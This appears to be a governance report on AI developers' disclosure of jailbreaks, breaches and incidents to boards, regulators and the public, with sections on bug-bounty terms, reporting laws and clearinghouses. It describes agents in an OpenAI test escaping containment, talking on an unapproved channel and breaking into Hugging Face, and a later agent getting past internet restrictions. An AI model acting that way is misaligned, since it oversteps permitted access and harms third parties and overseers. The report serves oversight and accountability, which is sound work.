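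The sample included many companies that build on other companies' models or sell tools for data analysis, which helps explain the high share with no channel. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel. The figure for jailbreaks comes from very few companies, and several have changed their policies since the study ended in August 2025. The figure still suggests that companies have trouble fitting jailbreaks into programmes designed for software flaws.

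Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because fully preventing them may be infeasible. The first reason is fair when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude, but not when the user is planning an attack on someone else. The second is true of jailbreaks in general, but it is a poor reason to turn reports away, because a developer that can't permanently fix a problem needs a steady supply of reports to keep its protections current.

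Google has also argued that repairing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google relies on the reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could report individual responses but found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI takes reports by email. Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model would give guidance on chemical weapons, and got only an automated reply.

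OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each company must first accept the researcher, who then signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent.

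Confidentiality is useful here because a jailbreak of this kind could help someone kill many people before the developer blocks it. Covering resolved jailbreaks can make sense too, since a small variation on an old one may still work. But these terms amount to an embargo with no end date, so the finder loses the power to publish if the company stalls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the terms don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. A finder who thought management was ignoring a report might also be unsure whether she could write to a director.

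They conclude that the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. This is a judgment about motives, and both men have an interest in better reporting channels. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers, and he complains that the companies dispute his ratings and set repair dates on their own. But the terms are as broad as the two men say, and a company that only wanted time for repairs could set a date after which disclosure is allowed.

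After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic accepted looser terms in a new programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, which is plausible given the timing. The terms may also be looser because defenders can respond to a leaked cyber jailbreak by patching the software it helps to attack, while no equivalent fix would protect people from a chemical weapon.

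### A coordinator for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would take reports all year, rate them on one published scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund the developers provide. It would also publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long repairs take. Directors could use those figures to compare their company with its competitors without relying on management.

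Developers may resist telling governments at the same time as everyone else. In June, the US government forced a model offline about a day after hearing about a jailbreak. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage companies from being open with officials. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, but a company that hasn't been through such a dispute might prefer to say less. CNAS proposes an intake process inside the government, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. That could make companies more reluctant to report, but it would give officials a tested rating before they acted.

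Parts of a clearinghouse already exist. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use this channel more and to publish how much they use it.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems and found that finders have to notify each developer separately, so they built a tool called FLARE-AI. A finder fills in one form, with only six required fields, and chooses who should receive it from a list of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. The tool doesn't keep a copy unless asked, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed jailbreaks that an attacker could steal. The team consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but hasn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more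 reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI delivers reports but leaves the recipients to arrange the embargo. If a finder sends a jailbreak to five companies, someone still has to get them to agree on a disclosure date. CERT/CC is on the list of recipients and could do this. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, which a coordinator would need to know first.

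Companies may also avoid keeping good records of jailbreaks. Legal scholars have warned that a developer that documents its models' risks may help future plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some reports go unanswered because companies fear this. The same fear could keep jailbreaks out of board papers, so directors should make clear that they expect to see them there.

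### What an overseer needs in order to judge an unfixed jailbreak

None of these channels leads to a company's board, so directors depend on what management tells them. They can judge a jailbreak without seeing the prompt, but they need more than a severity rating. On 12 June, Anthropic's directors would have needed to know that officials and the company disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. A notice should therefore include who chose the rating and whether the finder or anyone else disputes it.

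Developers should also explain the word "narrow". Anthropic uses it for a jailbreak that unlocks one specific behaviour, but one behaviour can still be dangerous. In a notice, the developer can name the general kind of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and say whether the jailbreak works across that whole field or only for a few requests. The developer should also say whether it works only in conversation or also when the model is acting on its own.

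The overseer also needs a list of exposed models, including those that only staff or selected partners use, since these may have weaker safeguards, as Mythos 5 did. If the jailbreak probably works on other companies' models, she should hear whether anyone has told those companies. The jailbreak can still cause harm if competitors have the same problem, though management may cite their exposure as a reason not to worry. Withdrawing one model would achieve less in that case.

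The developer should next tell the overseer what temporary protections are in place and whether they cover every route to the model. Customers could reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own products, and a filter on one route may not protect another. The developer should also explain how much the protections hinder honest users. If a stricter filter would stop most attacks but block many ordinary requests, the overseer may want to decide whether to use it, or to restrict the model to known customers for a while.

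Some risk will remain after all this, and management should describe it with test results where it can. Anthropic's figure of "over 99% blocked" is a good start, but it applies to one specific method. A committee would also want the result for close variations, the number of attempts an attacker can make before the company notices, and the name of whoever ran the test. The committee can then decide whether to keep the model available. A better attack could make those results out of date, so the notice should give the date of the next test in place of the fix date that a software flaw notice would give.

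## Infrastructure weaknesses and breaches: what AI developers told their boards and outsiders

A company can fix a flaw in its own servers, whereas a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. Once the flaw is fixed, attackers gain much less from learning about the breach, so the main reason for an embargo is gone. Even so, one AI developer kept a breach from the public for more than a year, while other breaches became public within days. The date a breach became public is usually easy to find, but the date the board learned of it is hard to establish.

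### OpenAI's 2023 breach

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at an all-hands meeting that April, but they didn't tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it. The Star's reprint of the Times article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, doesn't say when executives told the board.

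The executives decided not to disclose the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign government.

The first reason is a fair test of whether customers need a warning. The second depended on knowing who the hacker was, and a company that doesn't call the police has to rely on its own guess. Some employees feared that China could steal OpenAI's technology too, and the breach made people question how seriously the company took security. The stakes looked lower then, though. Even in 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology probably wouldn't do society great harm. But neither of OpenAI's reasons was that publication would have hurt someone.

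Shortly before the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager working to prevent serious harm from future AI, wrote a memo that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After the breach, he also sent it to a couple of board members.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives his account of what followed. The directors apparently pressed management about security, management was very unhappy that he had gone to them, and human resources gave him an official warning. When OpenAI fired him in 2024, he says, it told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again.

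OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI also complained that he had shared a document containing sensitive information with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says he had removed anything sensitive, that sharing such documents was normal at the time, and that the line OpenAI objected to repeated a timetable the company had already published.

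The spokesperson's denial covers the dismissal but not the earlier warning, which matters more for what a board can find out. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #8* that, if Aschenbrenner's account is true, OpenAI had "an active policy of hiding mission-critical information" from its directors. But one warning doesn't establish a policy. Aschenbrenner also said, in Mowshowitz's summary, that human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, so the department may have objected to the memo's content as well as its recipients. Still, any colleague who heard about the warning would probably have hesitated to write to a director.

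### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws while acting on their own over many steps. Some of the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), parts of the company had seen warning signs for almost two months before anyone connected them.

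In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unapproved message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal service that supplied software to the agents. They took the service offline and reported a flaw in its software to the maker, JFrog, the next day. But the people leading the response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by a different route on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

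Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the attackers. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

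OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. Its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) mentioned an unknown flaw in another company's software but didn't name the product, because the vendor was still working on a patch. OpenAI named the product a week later. Withholding the name until then was sensible, since other companies were running the same software.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. OpenAI promised a technical report but, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), gave no timetable. The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement.

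In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the board's Safety and Security Committee on new controls and their impact. OpenAI hasn't published the date of the first briefing. If the committee had received a notice on 5 July, it could have asked whether the tests should resume on 7 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face. It might well have accepted the answer, because the responders believed they had closed the way in.

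### What METR could examine and publish

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. Two of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

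The researchers had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI initially gave them only about 285 of those records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that its evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 records, some of which the team had already seen.

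OpenAI also decided what METR would investigate. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope too, so METR couldn't judge how staff had responded to the warnings. OpenAI concedes in its own report that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response, but it left that subject to a separate review, which was still under way. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the two reports at 37 and 91 pages. Neither explains why the early warnings didn't lead to action, which is what a director would most want to know.

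OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms and scope. METR's private version quoted over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained the main model involved. METR attributes these cuts to intellectual property. It says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

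These cuts protected trade secrets, and nothing suggests that they hid an unfixed flaw. A company may reasonably keep trade secrets from competitors, but that doesn't justify keeping them from its own directors.

A reader commenting on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US agency for transport accidents has. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings, would do well to ask for the private version as well.

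### New deadlines for incidents

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in which its models had misbehaved, the earliest from the previous October. It also announced deadlines for reporting such incidents to the public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which usually involve other companies, take longer. Security concerns, legal duties and another company's disclosure embargo can delay the details, but OpenAI may publish an initial notice first.

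The first test came on 20 September, when an agent got past restrictions on internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI reported this on 25 September, the fifth business day, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). It hadn't yet confirmed that it had closed the gap, but it had stopped running its most capable models in the meantime. The report may not have covered everything. Transluce had said earlier that week that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI hadn't responded to questions about that.

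These deadlines would have been too slow for Hugging Face. Six business days from the discovery on 5 July would have ended on 13 July, the last day of the break-in, and 12 on 21 July, when OpenAI made a public disclosure anyway. Public deadlines have to leave time to establish the facts, but a private notice to a committee needs much less time because the company can correct it the next day without embarrassment.

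OpenAI has also changed how it responds to incidents. Under the plan it published in August, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must respond and who may approve a restart. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

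The August plan sets no time limit for telling the Safety and Security Committee about a breach. The committee has considerable powers on paper, but it can't use them if it doesn't know about the breach. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards for advanced models, management accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also require the company to reduce risks, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring.

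### Cathedral and Anthropic

OpenAI set its own September deadlines and can change them. Anthropic had less control over the timing in October 2026, when the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said the agents got in through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages.

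Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the agents had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

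Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. A dramatic break-in is good advertising for a security start-up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The accounts are also partly compatible, since an intruder can miss the most valuable files and still reach things that employees and customers expect to stay private.

Because an outsider found the weakness, Anthropic couldn't keep the intrusion quiet indefinitely, despite the strict terms it sets for finders. But Cathedral's agents reached real people's information to demonstrate the weakness. If the flaw was in the other company's product, that company's other customers may have been exposed too. That would justify withholding technical details until the company had fixed the flaw, but it wouldn't justify hiding the intrusion from Anthropic's directors.

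### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three were accused of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). A week later, they sent an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

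OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies on handling information. It didn't say publicly what information it meant or name the organisation, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

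The three researchers gave different accounts of their firings. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during its investigation, said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure advanced models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

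Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and the three have an interest in how people see their dismissal. By Wang's account, her case isn't about sharing information with an outside group. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't happened. METR was among the four outside reviewers OpenAI named in November.

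Korbak's case is the most relevant to embargoes. He was supposed to give an outside reviewer information that most employees had to keep confidential. A written list of what he could share and whom to ask about anything else would have protected both him and OpenAI.

### Whether staff may go to a director

A need-to-know rule normally forbids people on an approved list from telling anyone else about a flaw. If management draws up the list and leaves the directors off, an engineer who warns a director breaks the rule, however serious the flaw. The rule is meant to keep secrets from attackers, but it then also lets management decide what the directors who supervise it learn.

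Companies have decent reasons to make employees go through their managers first. Employees may be wrong about a flaw or put dangerous technical detail in an ordinary email. Some will try to use the board to reopen an argument they lost elsewhere. A committee of part-time directors also can't investigate hundreds of complaints.

These are reasons to control how employees contact directors, but they don't justify a ban. A company could let employees use a protected system to notify the director who is its contact and explain why they think the board hasn't heard. For employees to trust the system, the company would have to promise in writing not to punish anyone who uses it in good faith, even if the warning turns out to be wrong.

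Under such a rule, Aschenbrenner could have sent his memo to the directors without asking anyone, but would still have needed permission to give a document to outside researchers. Unlike directors, those researchers owe the company no duty of confidentiality unless they have signed an agreement.

OpenAI's September procedure doesn't go this far. It lets an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, but is overruled, take the matter to senior leadership. This is useful if a middle manager made the decision, but if senior leadership made it, the employee is appealing to the people who overruled her.

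### Secrecy after a breach

The table compares the four breaches. "Not on record" means that the published accounts discussed here don't give the answer.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic and Cathedral, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company knew | By April 2023 | 5 July for its own systems; 20 July for Hugging Face | Incident on 20 September; date of discovery not on record | Not on record |
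| Board knew | Date not on record | Committee briefings under way by 21 July; first date not on record | Not on record | Not on record |
| Staff knew | April 2023 | Some from late May; company-wide date not on record | Not on record | Not on record |
| Outside reviewers | Not on record | METR and Redwood on site from 29 July | Not on record | Not on record |
| Authorities | OpenAI told none | Hugging Face contacted the FBI; contact by OpenAI not on record | Not on record | Not on record |
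| Public knew | July 2024, from the press | 21 July; full report 26 August | 25 September | October 2026 |
| Withheld from the public | The whole breach, for about 15 months | The faulty product's name for a week; some of METR's evidence permanently | Not on record | Not on record |
| Secrecy protected an open weakness | Not on record | Yes for the product's name; apparently not for METR's evidence | Published before OpenAI had confirmed the repair | Not on record |

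The public record doesn't show when directors first heard about the problem in any of these cases or in the Fable 5 dispute. A company may have told its board promptly and seen no reason to announce it, so the missing dates don't prove that directors were uninformed, but without them nobody outside can check.

Companies have less reason to keep a breach secret than an unfixed flaw. Publishing an unfixed flaw that no attacker has found could lead someone to exploit it. After a breach, at least one intruder already knows the way in, and once the company closes it, a description won't help anyone else get into the same system. Secrecy also keeps the news from people who could still protect themselves, such as a customer who needs to change a password or another company with the same intruder.

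On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Within a day, the two companies compared their evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack. If Hugging Face had kept its breach secret even from other companies, they might have taken much longer to make the connection.

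A company can also wrongly believe it has closed the way in. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service on 6 July and blocked the route it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet two days later. So a company has some reason to wait until someone has tested the repair before publishing details. In the meantime, it should tell its overseers that it believes the way in is closed, and who has checked.

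Secrecy is still justified in some situations after a breach. If the intruder may still be inside, an announcement could prompt them to hide or destroy evidence. Stolen passwords may work until the company replaces them all. If the intruder used a flaw in a widely used product, naming the flaw would endanger every other customer until the vendor releases a patch, as with JFrog's software in July. Police may also ask for time to identify a suspect. All of these reasons are temporary, so the company can record which one applies and when it will review it.

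Embarrassment and the wish to protect trade secrets are reasons for secrecy that have no set end date. But a company can protect its trade secrets by leaving them out of an announcement, as OpenAI did with METR's report, without hiding the breach itself. In 2023, OpenAI could have told the public that someone had copied internal discussions and kept their contents private.

When the intruder is the company's own AI model, there is less reason to delay disclosure, because the company can switch the model off. OpenAI did so in September and published within a week. It stopped the July test runs soon after the alert on the 19th, but did not halt all use of the main model involved until the 25th. Once the agents had stopped, OpenAI no longer risked alerting the intruder, but it still had to protect JFrog's other customers.

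## Reports to governments and investors that an embargo cannot postpone

An AI developer may set its own deadlines, as OpenAI did in September, but it must also meet legal reporting deadlines, which an embargo can't postpone. Most of these start only when attackers exploit a flaw or someone suffers harm, so a company can usually keep an unexploited flaw secret until it has a fix. If the flaw leads to a breach, several deadlines may begin within days of each other. The reports go to different authorities, and none has to go to the company's directors.

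| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A determination that such an incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
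| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; 14 days after a fix or workaround for the final report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
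| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company decides that a cyber incident is material to investors | Four business days | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but all covered developers must report incidents, though only those involving models above the computing threshold. A developer may therefore have to report an incident involving its largest model but not one involving a smaller model that more people use.

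California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Under the enacted text, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

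A jailbreak that nobody has used to do harm fits none of these descriptions, and the theft of a company's most advanced model doesn't fit them until someone gets hurt. This also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents and so doesn't yet cover a theft that is about to cause its first injury.

The short report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public records law. Officials may still pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks such as harm to the developer's cybersecurity. From 2027, the emergency office will publish anonymised totals each year.

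Large developers must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to know. The state could learn this way of a serious weakness that hasn't hurt anyone, though perhaps not for months.

New York's law isn't in force yet. Its amendments bring it close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for an incident report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the law defines a large developer by the same $500 million in revenue. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation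 and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk says the new office may accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. California's emergency office has a similar power.

The main difference is that New York sets a 72-hour deadline, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). But New York's 72 hours may start later. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), published before the final amendments, quotes a description of the 72 hours as running from a determination that an incident has occurred. On that reading, if a company learned of an injury on 1 March 2027 and spent 20 days deciding whether its stolen model was responsible, it would have until 24 March to tell New York. California's deadline would have passed on 16 March, unless the company could argue that it "discovered" the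 incident only when it finished investigating.

### The two European laws

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including American companies that offer these models in Europe. It presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

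The Act sets no fixed reporting deadlines for these developers, so the general-purpose AI code of practice supplies them. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm. If the incident continues, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

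A developer that signed the code would therefore have five days to tell the AI Office about stolen weights, though California might never hear about the theft. The developer's report covers what happened, the harm, the model's part in it and the company's response, and more detail on the causes follows as the investigation proceeds. EU officials must keep trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports private.

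The code may also lead signatories to report some unused jailbreaks to the AI Office. They submit a report arguing that each covered model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if they learn something that materially undermines the argument. A universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons could well do that, even if nobody had used it.

The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Since 11 September 2026, its reporting rules have applied to manufacturers of software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and are sold in the EU. An AI developer's desktop app, or a coding tool that its customers install, would be covered. A website that runs entirely on the developer's own servers mostly falls outside the Act, but a remote service that an installed product needs in order to work can fall within it.

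Manufacturers must report a flaw once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. This probably excludes most jailbreaks, since people who use them are usually misusing their own accounts. A flaw that a researcher has found and nobody has exploited is also exempt, so most embargoes can last as long as planned.

The first reports require little technical detail. In the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer mainly reports that attackers are using a flaw in a particular product and lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available. The 72-hour notice adds the general nature of the flaw and of the attack, any protections, and how sensitive the manufacturer considers the information. A full description, including the flaw's severity and impact, can wait for the final report, by which time a fix or workaround exists. Even under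 an embargo, the manufacturer can't wait for a patch before telling affected users about the exploited flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

### What listed companies must tell investors

The SEC's 2023 rule applies to companies listed in the United States, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. It will apply to Anthropic once the company's planned share sale makes it a public reporting company.

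A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not delay this decision unreasonably. On the form, it must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. A flaw that nobody has exploited isn't an incident under the rule. Whether an incident is material also depends on the company's size and business. Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, might reasonably judge a theft immaterial even if the same theft would alarm investors in a company that sells little except AI models.

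An instruction to the form lets the company leave out technical information about its systems, its planned response or possible vulnerabilities if the detail would impede its response or repairs. The company can't use this instruction to hide the breach itself, so investors receive something like a notice even if the vulnerability hasn't been fixed.

Only the US Attorney General can postpone the filing on national security or public safety grounds, by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days for national security alone, for a maximum of 120. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. These rules don't prevent a company from telling its own directors.

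### Gold Eagle and Anthropic's promises

US officials can also learn of unfixed flaws through voluntary channels. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days of 2 June. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning, check findings and help distribute patches, "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" and operators of critical infrastructure.

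The government announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July. Officials said then that it had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but they gave no figures (White House, 2026). A month later, the public still knew little about how it worked, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Reports come in through VINCE, a platform run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Software sorts them before they reach CERT/CC's analysts.

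Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's jailbreak report for Anthropic, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expected most finders to keep going to the vendor first. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the project because Congress had given much of this work to CISA. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had also recently started coordination projects. Moussouris, Lorenc and Stamos know the field well, although Lorenc runs a competing project.

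Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that sending flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advised companies to check whether a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information would protect them. That law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

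Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and a company with an active breach must still report it through existing channels. Anthropic made a separate promise about jailbreaks on 30 June, when the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. It promised to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can arrange independent tests, and will show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. Anthropic also promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to give selected agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

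These promises are useful but loose. Anthropic set no number of hours for "quickly", and because it didn't define "significant", it still decides which jailbreaks to report. It also didn't promise to tell its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust at the same time.

### A store of unfixed flaws

Every early report of an unfixed flaw creates another copy that attackers could steal. Moussouris made this objection in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, asking why anyone would hack a thousand organisations "when you can hit one bug jackpot". She also pointed out that access keys to CISA's cloud accounts had been in a public code repository for six months.

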